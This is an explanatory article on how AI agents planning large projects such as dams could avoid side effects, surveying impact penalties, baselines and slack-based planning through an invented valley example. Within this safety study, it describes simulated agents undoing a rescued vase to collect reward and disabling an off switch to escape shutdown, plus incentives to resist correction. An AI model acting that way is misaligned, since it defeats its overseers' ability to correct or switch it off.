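# Avoiding side effects when an AI agent plans infrastructure and settlements

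## What side effects are and why large projects make them hard to avoid

In research on artificial intelligence (AI), a side effect is a change an agent causes that its task did not require and its designers did not want or did not consider. An agent is any system that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. Research on side effects took its present form in 2016 and has mostly used imaginary household robots and small simulated worlds. Proposed remedies include impact penalties, which lower an agent's score when it changes its surroundings, and planning methods that restrict the agent's actions or make it ask people first. Dams, roads and new settlements are a harder case because they are meant to change their surroundings.

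Suppose a town runs short of water every summer, and its council asks an AI agent to secure the supply. The agent can build a large dam (A), build a smaller dam (B), or do nothing. Dam A would meet the town's whole demand even in a drought, but it would also flood farmland and a village, cut the valley road and harm a fishery. Dam B would leave the town somewhat short in the driest years, but it would flood only rough pasture and spare the village, the road and most of the fish. The council doesn't think to mention the village, and scores each option by the extra water it delivers, giving 10 points to A, 8 to B and 0 to doing nothing.

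### How a task becomes a reward

The usual mathematical model of such a choice is the Markov decision process. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, sets it out in full. Time runs in steps. At each step the world is in some state and the agent takes an action. The world then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action, and the agent receives a reward, which is a single number. A policy is the agent's rule for acting: for every state, it gives the probability of each action. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward, and designers usually discount later rewards by a factor γ between 0 and 1, so that the total is

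R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

The Q-value of an action is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes that action now and follows its policy afterwards. If the council's scores are Q-values, Dam A has a Q-value of 10, Dam B has 8 and inaction has 0, so the agent builds Dam A. Researchers call the action of doing nothing for one step a no-op.

All of this applies beyond robots. A step can be a stage of decision instead of a fraction of a second. The chapter's examples of actions range from motor voltages to the decision to go to graduate school, so choosing a dam also counts as an action.

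The chapter also advises designers to reward what they want achieved, not how the agent achieves it. A chess program should be rewarded for winning and not for capturing pieces, or it may find a way to capture pieces and still lose. This works for chess because the moves affect nothing outside the game. But an agent rewarded only for supplying a town with water could build a reservoir that floods a village, because the reward doesn't account for how the town gets its water.

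### Everything the reward leaves out

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives the standard illustration of the problem, in which a robot has to move a box across a room with a vase of water in its way. If the robot earns a reward only for moving the box, it will probably knock the vase over. The designer can add a penalty for knocking over the vase, but the room also has electrical sockets and walls, and nobody can list every possible disruption. An agent rewarded for only one aspect of a large environment is therefore indifferent to the rest. Amodei and colleagues concluded that such an agent might cause major disruption for a tiny gain on its task. In the invented valley the gain is 2 points, but the agent would still have flooded the village if Dam B had scored 9.9, because the score doesn't include the village.

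A footnote in the same paper connects this to the frame problem, a puzzle from early logic-based AI. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* explains it with two rules: painting an object changes its colour, and moving an object changes its position. If someone paints a red object blue and then moves it into the garden, these rules don't prove that it is still blue, because neither excludes the possibility that moving an object changes its colour. Listing every property that each action leaves unchanged would fix this, but 100 actions and 1,000 properties would require nearly 100,000 statements. Logicians have more or less solved this narrow version of the problem by assuming that an action leaves a property unchanged unless there is evidence to the contrary.

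Rewards have a similar difficulty. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) observes that a designer must specify what to do and also "the much larger space of what not to do". Designers easily forget the second part because their surroundings already satisfy most of it, as when the vases are unbroken and the village is dry. But if people have arranged a place to suit themselves, an arbitrary change to it is more likely to do harm than good, so a general penalty on change can replace a full list of what not to do, which nobody can write. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) splits the ideal reward into a task part and an environment part, and treats such a penalty as a coarse approximation of the environment part. The best-known penalties of this type are relative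 reachability and attainable utility preservation.

The logicians' success carries over only partly to designing an agent. They use their default to predict what an action will leave unchanged, but a designer is concerned with what it should leave unchanged. The default also works better for painting a chair, which leaves most of a room as it was, than for detonating a bomb (the encyclopedia's example), and building a dam is more like detonating a bomb. Philosophers still dispute a wider version of the frame problem, the question of how a reasoner could work out which of an action's countless consequences are relevant.

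Side effects can also arise because the agent's model of the world, not just its reward, is incomplete. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) points out that an agent's description of the state may include only the features its task needs. If a planner's map shows contours and river flows but not houses, no penalty computed from that map can account for flooded houses.

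### What counts as a side effect

The intended effect is water in the town's pipes. Some other changes are unavoidable, since either dam will flood some land and fewer people will need to haul water in August. The loss of the village is avoidable, because Dam B would deliver most of the water and leave the village in place.

Researchers define side effects in different ways. In *AI Safety*, an essay on measuring side effects, Krakovna (2018) defines a side effect as a disruption that is unnecessary for the agent's objective. By this definition, a robot causes a side effect if it breaks a vase it could have walked around, but not if it breaks eggs to make an omelette. Saisubramanian and colleagues use a broader definition that includes any undesired effect beyond the intended ones, avoidable or not. They mention a self-driving car that splashes pedestrians when every road to its destination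 has puddles.

Krakovna's narrower sense is more useful for comparing plans, because applying it means asking what else the agent could have done. But the answer depends heavily on how the task is worded. If the council insists on all 10 points, only Dam A qualifies, and flooding the village counts as a necessary effect instead of a side effect. If the council also allows leak repair, even flooding the pasture may become avoidable. So an agent could avoid every side effect in the narrow sense and still leave people homeless, and somebody has to decide separately whether the task is worth the harm it requires.

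Side effects also differ from accidents during learning. Lindner and colleagues offer a clean test: imagine an oracle that hands the agent the best possible policy for its reward. Any harm that would still happen comes from the reward, and they reserve the term for that. Harm that would disappear belongs to the study of safe exploration, for which Amodei and colleagues give the example of a cleaning robot that experiments with mopping and puts a wet mop in an electrical outlet. In the valley, an agent that opens a sluice gate to find out what happens, and washes away a campsite, has had an accident of learning. An agent that foresees every consequence of Dam A and builds it anyway has caused a side effect, and more skill would not have helped. (A dam that bursts is a third thing, a system failure, which Saisubramanian and colleagues set aside.)

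Ignorance can also contribute to side effects. Suppose an agent does not know that dams block migrating fish, and its reward gives fish no weight. To account for this harm in a real project, the agent would need both the ability to predict the loss of fish and a reward that gives them weight.

### From a vase to a valley

A fishery can dwindle for decades after a dam is built, whereas a vase breaks the moment a robot hits it. Discounting shrinks the fishery loss even when the reward includes it. With yearly steps and γ = 0.95, a loss in year 40 counts for about 14% of the same loss in year 1. Delayed harm also means delayed feedback, which Saisubramanian and colleagues list among the obstacles to learning about side effects from people. Feedback about a fishery could come long after anyone can move the dam.

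Small tasks, however, can also have irreversible effects, such as a broken vase. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments, already includes the problem of getting agents to minimise effects unrelated to their goal, "especially those that are irreversible or difficult to reverse". Large projects differ because they allow no second attempt. Saisubramanian and colleagues describe a robot vacuum cleaner in South Korea that caught the hair of a woman asleep on the floor, a hazard discovered only after the product went on sale there. The manufacturer can change the next version, but Dam A and the village have no next version, so it would be too late to discover side effects in use and then patch them.

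A large project also affects many people, who may disagree about its effects. The vase in the usual example has one owner, whose wishes nobody disputes. In the valley, the townspeople gain from the dam, the villagers lose their homes, and the fishers lose income to a project that does nothing for them. Amodei and colleagues described side effects as a proxy for negative externalities, meaning costs that fall on others, and added that there is no need to avoid a side effect that everyone likes. People disagree about almost every effect of a dam. When a side effect is unavoidable, Saisubramanian and colleagues would let the user's tolerance determine how much task performance to give up. Here the user is the council, but the people who would have to tolerate the side effects live up the valley.

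A designer also cannot avoid these conflicts by measuring change neutrally. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Krakovna said that an impact measure probably cannot be both free of human values and useful. Lindner and colleagues give the example of an agent that runs a chemical plant under a penalty on the mass of waste it releases. The penalty pushes the agent towards the reaction that produces the least waste, even though that waste may be toxic. A penalty on hectares of flooded land would have the same flaw, because flooding a small area that contains a village can do more harm than flooding a large area of scrub.

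Effects also add up across projects. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that six towns along one river each build a dam, and that each dam lets 80% of the migrating fish past. Only about 26% of the fish would get past all six. A planner who looks at one project at a time would see less harm from each new dam, because fewer fish are left to stop. The first dam stops 20% of the original run, and the sixth stops under 7% of it. A penalty on each agent for the fish its own dam stops would therefore fall as the river emptied. In 2020 Saisubramanian and colleagues described existing research as concerned with the effects of a single agent, and listed the combined effects of several agents as an open question.

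The most fundamental difference is probably that the task itself requires a large change. Amodei and colleagues wanted a penalty on change to steer an agent towards gentler ways of doing its job, while still allowing it to have an impact. In the vase example, even a crude measure of change can pick out the gentler route, because that route leaves the room almost untouched. Every version of the water project changes the valley a great deal, so the measure has to distinguish one large change from another by the features that people care about.

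Doing nothing can also cause harm. Lindner and colleagues give the example of a car on a highway, where doing nothing probably ends in a crash. Similarly, the town will keep running out of water if no dam is built. It is also less safe to assume that people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves when their council has just asked for a change. Shah and colleagues found a related limit in a method that infers people's wishes from what they have left intact. When the method was given a person's starting point, the agent broke a vase that stood far from any route the person would sensibly have taken, because the vase's survival was no evidence that the person cared about it. Likewise, the invented valley is dry partly because nobody ever had the means to flood it, so its dryness is weak evidence that people want it dry.

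### What kinds of evidence exist

Formal analysis can establish what an impact penalty does if its assumptions hold. Simulations can check whether an algorithm behaves that way in worlds small enough for the right answer to be obvious, and robot experiments add real objects and unreliable sensors. Computer-aided planning of actual dams and power grids can show whether software finds less harmful designs once people have specified the harms. Audits of environmental impact assessments, the forecasts legally required before a project is approved, can measure how well experts predict the effects a penalty would have to count. Records of displaced communities can show how large the losses are and who bears them. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) draws on 695 documented incidents involving agents already in use and notes that harms reach people other than the users, but the agents it describes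 run code, operate software and spend money. There appears to be no published test of an impact penalty on a real construction project.

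## How impact penalties work

Most published impact penalties fit one general form, which Lindner and colleagues set out. At every step the agent receives

reward = task reward − λ × d(s, b)

Here s is the actual state of the world and b is the baseline, the state designers compare it with. The deviation measure d expresses the difference as a number, and the penalty weight λ sets how much is subtracted from the task reward for each unit of deviation. The agent in the valley still builds Dam A if λ is zero and builds nothing if λ is huge.

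Forbidding irreversible changes outright, instead of penalizing them, would rule out breaking eggs for an omelette, however much somebody wanted one. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, prefer a penalty because it can outweigh the few seconds a robot saves by walking through a vase without outweighing the much larger reward for the omelette. In the valley, a ban would exclude Dam B along with Dam A. A penalty is still closely related to a limit. Lindner and colleagues point out that λ acts as a Lagrange multiplier, so choosing a λ amounts to choosing some cap on total impact that would lead to the same plan.

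### Comparing the world with one that has no agent

In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, Armstrong and Levinstein (2017) used a baseline world in which the AI was never turned on. To give that world a nonzero probability, they imagined that the switch-on signal travels along a wire through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. The penalty depends on how much the future would differ between a world where the signal arrives and one where it doesn't.

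No two futures match atom for atom, so Armstrong and Levinstein describe each one by a long list of coarse variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the brightness of nights at the South Pole and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. They would want millions or billions of these, so that an AI could hardly take over the world without disturbing some of them. If V stands for one complete set of values, the penalty is

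R = the maximum over all V of | P(V given X) − P(V given not-X) |

The impact penalty, R, is the largest difference the AI makes to the probability of any one outcome. To estimate R, the AI forecasts a set of variables twice, once with itself running and once without. It doesn't need exact measurements, because an estimate of R is enough. People have to choose the variables and leave out any that depend directly on whether the AI is running, such as its own electricity use.

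Taking the maximum gives no way to rank two large projects. Suppose the only variable on the list is the condition of the valley, which would certainly stay dry without the agent. Dam A would certainly flood a village and Dam B would certainly flood pasture. R is 1 for both dams, the highest possible value, because no probability can change by more than 1. However, Armstrong and Levinstein wanted to keep a very powerful AI's impact close to zero, and they mention softer versions of the formula. They also suggest replacing the variables with a large set of utility functions (numerical goals) and checking that turning the AI on makes little difference to the expected value of any of them. Attainable utility preservation (AUP) resembles this second suggestion.

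### Choosing a baseline, and when undoing is wanted

The simplest baseline is the agent's starting state. It works if nothing but the agent changes its surroundings. In a small test world that Krakovna and colleagues built in 2018, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer. Once the customer eats it, nobody can restore the starting state, so an agent with this baseline has a reason to take the dish off the belt. Researchers call this interference. In the valley, such an agent would have a reason to stop the villagers from building a school.

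The inaction baseline is the state that would have come about if the agent had done nothing since the start. Using this baseline removes the agent's reason to save the sushi, because the customer would have eaten it anyway.

The penalty causes problems again when the task is to prevent something. In another of these test worlds, the belt carries a vase that will fall off the end and break, and the agent earns 50 points for lifting it off. If the agent had done nothing, the vase would have broken, so an intact vase counts as a deviation from the baseline at every later step. Suppose the agent loses one point for each such step and 18 steps remain. It keeps 32 points if it leaves the vase safe, but nearly all 50 if it puts the vase straight back on the belt and lets it break. Some of the simulated agents did this, which is called undoing, or offsetting in the technical papers. Similarly, if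 the council gave the agent its whole reward on the day the reservoir first supplied the town, the agent would have a reason to drain the reservoir the next day.

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the stepwise inaction baseline to stop this. The baseline is the state that would result if the agent did nothing from the current step on, so each action incurs a penalty only once, when the agent takes it. After the agent rescues the vase, the vase would stay intact without further action, so leaving it alone incurs no penalty.

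Comparing outcomes after a single step misses delayed effects. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still whole one step later, and by the time it lands, the baseline also includes the broken vase. Designers therefore use rollouts, which simulate the future after the action and after a no-op, keep the agent idle from then on in both cases, and compare the results. The world model must predict far enough ahead to capture the effects. For a dam, that means until the reservoir has filled and the fish have stopped coming back. Lindner and colleagues object to simulating an idle agent, because an agent that has just jumped would then be unable to plan its landing. The same problem arises in construction. If each action is a day's work, the rollout from the first day ends with an abandoned trench and no reservoir.

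Sometimes people want an agent to undo the effects of its actions. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an agent that must open the front door to go to the store. If the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. The stepwise baseline with rollouts penalizes the agent for the vase when it opens the door, because in the simulated future the agent then stands idle and the vase falls. The penalty applies whether or not the agent later closes the door. One step later, the baseline already includes the vase falling, so the agent gains nothing by closing the door. The inaction baseline assumes the agent never left the house and the vase is whole, so the agent avoids a penalty by closing the door.

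| Baseline | Customer's sushi | Rescued vase | Open door |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Agent takes it away | Agent leaves it safe | Agent closes it |
| Inaction | Agent leaves it alone | Agent may put it back to break | Agent closes it |
| Stepwise inaction with rollouts | Agent leaves it alone | Agent leaves it safe | Agent leaves it open |

An agent building a dam should undo some of its effects and keep others. People want it to remove the haul road and fill in the quarry at the end, but not to drain the reservoir. Krakovna and colleagues distinguish these cases by whether the effect is part of the task. An agent sent to rescue a vase should leave it intact because that was the task, while an agent that opens a door to go to the store should close it because the open door was only a means of getting there. They recommend combining the inaction baseline with a task reward that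 continues for as long as the result lasts, so that the agent loses reward if it undoes the result.

Lindner and colleagues also see problems with continuing to reward the agent after it finishes a task. A reward large enough to prevent undoing may be large enough to make the agent ignore later side effects. Many tasks have no moment of completion. And an agent that keeps receiving reward for a finished task has a reason to resist shutdown. The recommendation fits the valley fairly well, since a town could easily reward the agent for each month of water, but the agent would lose that reward if the council switched it off. Lindner and colleagues would rather use a causal model of the task and let the agent undo anything except the consequences of reaching its goal. They know how to set this up for tasks with a definite end state, but leave open how to do it for other tasks.

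### Relative reachability

The baseline settles what designers compare the world with, but they still have to measure the difference. One natural measure is how hard it would be to get back. In their 2018 paper Krakovna and colleagues define the reachability of state y from state x as

R(x; y) = the highest expected value of γᴺ that any policy can achieve

where N is the number of steps the policy takes to get from x to y. With γ = 0.95, a state ten steps away has a reachability of about 0.60, and a state the agent can never reach has a reachability of 0. The unreachability penalty is then 1 − R(s; b).

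This penalty reaches its maximum of 1 as soon as the agent does one thing it can't reverse, so the agent gets the same penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred. This flaw matters most when the task itself requires something irreversible. Building either dam would incur the full penalty, so the agent would have no reason to prefer the less damaging one.

Relative reachability repairs this by looking at every state the world could be in, not only the baseline:

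d(s, b) = the average over all states x of max( R(b; x) − R(s; x), 0 )

The penalty is the average loss of reachability compared with the baseline. Suppose the valley could be in any of 1,000 states, all of them reachable if the agent does nothing. Dam A makes 400 of them permanently unreachable, and Dam B makes 50 permanently unreachable. With γ = 1, when all that matters is whether the agent can ever reach a state, the penalties are 0.4 and 0.05. Unlike Armstrong and Levinstein's proposal, this measure doesn't require a list of variables, because it is calculated from the states themselves.

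The exact method requires a lot of computation because it needs the reachability of every state from every other state, plus a simulator to produce the baseline. A valley described by just 30 yes-or-no features has about a billion states, and so about a billion billion pairs of states. Krakovna and colleagues say the method is not tractable beyond simple grid worlds and suggest using a set of representative states instead.

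Krakovna and colleagues also list two simplifications that matter for construction. First, the measure gives every state equal weight, although people value some far more than others, so losing the ability to stack gravel in a particular place counts as much as losing the ability to live in the village. Second, it counts the time it takes to reach a state but no other cost. If engineers could in principle tear Dam A down and rebuild the village, then with γ = 1 the village would count as fully reachable, however expensive the work. They propose weighting the states, with weights that could come from people's feedback, and adding a term for costs.

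### Attainable utility preservation

AUP replaces the reachability of states with the value of goals. The attainable utility of a goal is the most value the agent could still achieve for it from a given state. The designer picks some auxiliary goals, and the penalty for taking action a in state s is the total change in their attainable utilities compared with a no-op:

penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ | Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, no-op) |

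Qᵢ(s, a) is the Q-value of the action for auxiliary goal i, assuming the agent pursues that goal as well as possible afterwards. Turner and colleagues then divide by the total attainable utility under the no-op, so that the units of the auxiliary goals don't matter:

reward = task reward − λ × penalty(s, a) / Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, no-op)

Relative reachability is close to a special case, with one auxiliary goal for each state that consists of getting there, and with gains ignored.

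AUP is based on the idea that very different goals tend to depend on the same things. Spilled paint interferes with every goal that needs a clean floor, and a broken machine prevents work on every product it could make. Such damage probably also affects the goal the designer should have specified, even if nobody has written it down. Turner and colleagues tested this by choosing the auxiliary goals at random, and as few as five were enough to make agents avoid side effects in their small test worlds. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, by Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, later used a single random goal in much larger simulated worlds. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) still builds on the same penalty.

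AUP also takes less computation than relative reachability. The agent learns one set of Q-values for each auxiliary goal, so 30 goals require 30 sets, while relative reachability requires a value for every pair of states.

Stepwise impact penalties understate slow effects unless designers add rollouts. In an example from Turner and colleagues, an auxiliary goal earns one point for every step the agent stays switched on. With γ = 0.996, staying on forever is worth 1/(1 − γ) = 250. People will switch the agent off in two steps unless it disables the switch. Disabling the switch now is worth 250, but doing nothing for one step (a no-op) is worth 249, because the agent could still disable the switch at the next step. The penalty for escaping shutdown is therefore only 1, when it should be about 250. A rollout corrects this by simulating the agent staying idle until the switch-off.

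These Q-values measure only what the agent itself could achieve. *Towards a New Impact Measure*, the essay that proposed AUP, deliberately uses the agent's abilities as a stand-in for people's, which would be much harder to calculate. The two roughly match in a room with a vase, but they might not in the valley, where an agent with earth-moving machines could clear new fields on a hillside within a season. Flooding the old fields would then barely affect the agent's ability to farm, but the families who worked them would lose their living.

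### Why gains count as well as losses

Relative reachability counts only losses, because the "max" in its formula turns every gain into zero. AUP uses absolute values, so it penalizes making an auxiliary goal easier to achieve just as much as making it harder. This seems perverse, since people don't usually mind an agent becoming better at something they want.

Penalizing gains as well as losses discourages the agent from avoiding shutdown. Suppose that if the agent did nothing, people would switch it off to correct it. Once off, it could achieve nothing, so hiding or disabling the switch raises its attainable utility for almost every goal. A penalty that counts only losses ignores this increase, while one that also counts gains makes avoiding shutdown among the most heavily penalized actions. Two separate sets of simulations support this. In tests by Turner and colleagues, AUP with rollouts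 left the off switch alone, while a version that ignored gains disabled it. Krakovna and colleagues found the same difference with the inaction baseline, for both relative reachability and AUP.

*Towards a New Impact Measure* gives a more general argument. Spending resources on one goal leaves fewer for others, which appears as a loss, and gathering power makes nearly every goal easier, which appears as a gain. The essay includes a proof that an agent can't change its prospects for its own goal without also changing its prospects for at least one other, so every plan that advances the task incurs some penalty. But the proof assumes that the auxiliary goals include every computable goal. With only 30 random goals, or three that a council has picked, a plan might well advance the task without changing the agent's prospects for any of them.

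Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that a penalty that counts gains can discourage an agent from making changes people would welcome. If the agent in Lindner and colleagues' chemical plant example discovered how to remove carbon dioxide from the air for free, an impact penalty would discourage it from doing so. This problem would be common in public works projects, because their purpose is to bring about welcome changes.

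### The two dams under AUP

Suppose the council has rescored its options at 12 for Dam A, 9 for Dam B and 0 for doing nothing. The designer picks three auxiliary goals: farming the valley, using the road and running the fishery. Each has an attainable utility of 10 if the council does nothing. All the numbers are invented.

| Auxiliary goal | No-op | Dam A | Dam B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farming | 10 | 2 | 9 |
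| Road | 10 | 4 | 10 |
| Fishery | 10 | 5 | 8 |
| Average change from no-op | 0 | 6.33 | 1 |

The last row uses a plain average, as *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli, 2022) does. Dividing by the no-op total, as in the 2019 version, would multiply every λ below by ten. Dam A is worth 12 − 6.33λ to the agent, Dam B is worth 9 − λ, and doing nothing is worth 0. Dam B beats Dam A when λ is above about 0.56 and beats doing nothing when λ is below 9. The top of that range is 16 times the bottom, so the designer has plenty of room for error in setting λ.

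None of the three auxiliary goals covers the village, but the agent spares it because the dam that would flood it would also flood the farmland and cut the road. AUP's inventors hoped for this kind of protection, but it depends on the harms occurring together. If a third dam flooded only the houses, all three attainable utilities would stay at 10 and the penalty would be zero.

Adding a fourth auxiliary goal, supplying the town with water, raises both dams' average penalties. The goal's attainable utility is 2 if the agent does nothing and 10 after either dam is built, a change of 8. The average penalty becomes (8 + 6 + 5 + 8)/4 = 6.75 for Dam A and (1 + 0 + 2 + 8)/4 = 2.75 for Dam B. The agent now chooses Dam B only when λ is between 0.75 and about 3.27. At λ = 5, it would have built Dam B under the old list but now builds nothing.

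Of the 11 points of change that Dam B causes, 8 come from the water it was supposed to deliver, so most of its measured impact is the project's intended benefit. A designer could leave the town's water off the list, but that means deciding in advance which changes are benefits, which AUP was meant to make unnecessary. If the goals are drawn at random, the designer can't leave water out, because many of the goals will happen to be easier with more water. The designer could also ignore gains. Dam B's penalty would then fall to 0.75 and the range would widen to between 0.75 and 12, but the agent could again escape shutdown without penalty. In a larger project, the range can disappear.

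### Rewarding the ability to do the next task

Krakovna and colleagues went back in 2020 to ask why side effects matter at all, and answered that people may want the agent to do something else in the same place afterwards. An agent that has broken the vase can't later put flowers in it. They considered the existing penalties somewhat ad hoc and tried to derive one from this idea. In their method the agent earns a bonus, on top of its task reward, for how well it could carry out a future task that it doesn't know yet:

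bonus(s) = β × D × Σᵢ F(i) × Vᵢ(s)

F(i) is the probability that task i comes next. Krakovna and colleagues make every possible goal state equally likely. Vᵢ(s) is the expected value of γᴺ, where N is the number of steps the agent would need to finish task i from state s. D, which equals 1 in a final state and 1 − γ before that, spreads the bonus over time. The weight β has the same role as λ.

On its own, this bonus encourages interference. If a person is eating, every future task that involves the food is about to become impossible, so the agent has a reason to take the food away. Krakovna and colleagues therefore add an imaginary reference agent that has done nothing since the start. Both agents then attempt the future task, and the real one earns its bonus only when both have finished, which gives

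Vᵢ(s, b) = the expected value of γ raised to the larger of N and N′

where N′ is the number of steps the reference agent needs. Take γ = 0.95 and a task that the agent could finish in five steps and the reference agent in three. The agent's bonus for it is 0.95⁵, or about 0.77, where it could have had about 0.86 by doing nothing. If the agent needed only one step, it would still get 0.86, because it would have to wait for the reference agent. It loses when it makes future tasks harder and gains nothing when it makes them easier.

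The paper proves that in a world without chance this bonus never rewards interference, and that it creates the same incentives as relative reachability with an inaction baseline. The agent in the valley could therefore bring water to the town without being penalized for that benefit. The same rule gives the wider range of 0.75 to 12 when applied to the four auxiliary goals above. The bonus presumably also shares relative reachability's weakness over shutdown.

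The proof doesn't extend to environments with random events. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a person who walks into a room and has a one in ten chance of knocking over a vase. The agent should leave the person alone if they are going to knock it over, and otherwise avoid breaking the vase itself. Its actions therefore have to be compared with a baseline in which the same random events occur, not with an average over all possible outcomes. A programmer can do this in a simulation by reusing the same random numbers, but it is unclear how to do it elsewhere. A planner can't rerun forty years of rainfall over a valley to see what would have happened without a dam.

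The method also takes a lot of computation because it needs values for many future tasks and a simulation of the reference agent for each. The exact version ran out of memory on a puzzle with three boxes and three coins. Using a small neural network to estimate the values instead made the method less reliable at avoiding side effects.

### When the true goal arrives late

Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), the source of the plain average above, also address the more basic question of what problem all these penalties are meant to solve. They argue that the problem is that the agent acts before it knows its real goal. In their model, a person knows the true reward, while the agent has only a probability distribution over possible rewards. The person reveals the true reward at a random time. Until then the agent can learn nothing more about it, and afterwards it pursues that reward as well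 as it can.

A small example shows why this favours caution. Suppose the council will announce next year whether it cares only about water or also about the village. Engineers could raise Dam B later but could not undo Dam A. If only water matters, Dam A is worth 12, and Dam B with a later extension is worth 11. If the village matters too, Dam A is worth 2 and Dam B is worth 9. If the two announcements are equally likely, Dam A is worth 7 on average and Dam B is worth 10. The agent should build Dam A only if it is more than 87.5% sure that the village won't matter.

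Turner and colleagues prove that this trade-off holds in general. An agent's expected total reward in their model is the sum of two parts: the reward it can expect to collect before the announcement, averaged over the possible goals, and its expected ability to pursue whichever goal the person then reveals. When the chance of an announcement is the same at every step, p, the best policy in the meantime is the one that maximises

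average reward − p/(1 − p) × (average attainable value under the baseline − average attainable value now)

with later steps discounted by (1 − p)γ. The averages run over the possible true rewards. This has the shape of an impact penalty, with p/(1 − p) where λ would be. If the chance of correction at each step is 10%, the weight is about 0.11, at 50% it is 1, and at 90% it is 9. So the weight should be larger when people are likely to correct the agent soon. In the 2019 paper, Turner and colleagues had described λ only loosely, as the designer's belief about how wrong the specified reward might be.

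The theorem supports keeping options open, but not AUP in particular. Turner and colleagues say that they have not derived any existing method as a solution to their problem, and that the choice of baseline and of absolute values "remains more of an art than a science". In their formula, the baseline never affects which action is best, because nothing the agent does can alter it. The formula also has no absolute value, so a gain in attainable value counts in the agent's favour. If the four auxiliary goals from the valley stood in for the possible true goals, Dam B would earn a bonus, since the 8 points of water outweigh the 3 points of damage. Disabling an off switch would also earn a bonus. The model leaves that danger out by assuming that the person's message always gets through, but Turner and colleagues warn that where people and an agent share a world, an agent that builds up its own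 abilities may prevent them from correcting it.

They also checked whether AUP does well by their standard. In two small grid worlds, they let agents act for ten steps, then revealed one of 1,000 random goals and compared AUP with an ordinary agent. AUP scored higher on 78% of the goals in the world where the danger was getting a crate stuck in a corner, but on only 49% in the world where the danger was bumping into a person. They couldn't explain the difference.

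For a dam, the most important assumption is that somebody will reveal the true goal while the agent can still act on it. Turner and colleagues show that as the expected wait grows without limit, the agent does best by maximising its average reward, and keeping options open is worth nothing. The model also assumes one person with one true goal. In the valley, the council would announce the goal, and the villagers' wishes would count only if the council included them.

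## Planning methods that limit the agent or make it ask first

Impact penalties discourage change in general, but other planning methods use knowledge about which changes people mind. Some let the agent give up part of its task reward to avoid harms that people have pointed out. Some make it ask before it changes anything, and others measure what other people could still do afterwards. These methods depend on that knowledge, which may be the hardest part to get when the agent is planning a dam.

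### Ranking the task above side effects

To set a penalty weight, a designer has to decide how much task reward a unit of harm is worth, which requires comparisons nobody knows how to make, such as how many litres of water equal a road. In *A Multi-Objective Approach to Mitigate Negative Side Effects* (2020), Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein instead ranked the objectives, so that the agent pursues its task first and reduces side effects second. The slack, δ, sets how much task reward the agent may give up to reduce side effects. They developed the method further in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (2022).

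The agent works out the Q-value of every action for its task, written Q₁, and keeps the actions that come close enough to the best one:

allowed actions in state s = every a for which max Q₁(s, a′) − Q₁(s, a) ≤ (1 − γ)δ

From these, it chooses the actions with the lowest expected penalty for side effects. The factor 1 − γ keeps the loss allowed at each step small enough that the losses add up to no more than δ.

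In the valley, the council scored Dam A at 10 and Dam B at 8. If the slack for the whole project is below 2, only Dam A qualifies and the agent floods the village, whether it has ten residents or ten thousand. Under an impact penalty, a large enough harm would instead outweigh the extra water.

The step-by-step rule works poorly for choosing a dam. With γ = 0.95 and δ = 2, it allows a loss of only 0.1 at any one step. That suits a robot making small detours, but choosing Dam B loses 2 points in a single decision, so the rule would exclude it. To allow Dam B, the designer would have to set δ = 40, which is four times the value of the whole project. Applying the slack to complete plans makes more sense.

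Saisubramanian and colleagues also calculate the slack by having the agent solve the task twice, first with every action available and then with all the harmful actions disabled, and taking the difference. If only damage to the village, the road and the farmland counts as harm, the slack is 10 − 8 = 2. If flooding pasture counts too, no dam remains and the calculation returns infinity, so somebody has to choose the slack by judgement. For test problems where side effects were unavoidable, they used 15% of the expected cost of the task, because the slacks they had calculated for other problems usually fell within that. In the valley, 15% of Dam A's score is 1.5, which would leave only Dam A.

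The agent starts without knowing what its side effects are. It collects feedback, trains a model that predicts the penalty for each action, and plans again with that model. The tests used simulated 15-by-15 grids, in which an agent pushed a box around a rug or drove past puddles without splashing pedestrians. Feedback worked much less well when the researchers removed the floor type from the box-pushing agent's description of the world, because the agent could no longer represent why pushing the box was sometimes unacceptable.

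Saisubramanian and colleagues intend their method, which always puts the task first, for side effects that are undesirable but not safety-critical, and that appear immediately after the action. They argue that for these, a ranking is easier for users to understand and control than a weight, and that it limits how much task performance can be lost. Damage to a view might qualify, but the method is unsuitable for protecting a village, which would need a separate, firm limit.

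When no plan avoids the harm, people can sometimes change the surroundings instead. In the same paper, Saisubramanian and colleagues call this environment shaping. The agent shares a map and examples of what it plans to do. A person estimates the side effects and picks the modification that reduces them most for its cost. The agent then plans again on the modified map, and the person keeps the change only if it reduces the harm and the agent can still do its task within the slack. For Dam A, the council could test raising the valley road or adding a fish ladder in the plan without building either.

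Planning for a river with several dams requires more than one agent. Choudhury, Saisubramanian and colleagues (2024) extended the ranking with slack to cooperating agents in *Minimizing Negative Side Effects in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems*. Their method addresses side effects caused by interactions among a limited subset of the agents.

### Asking which features may change

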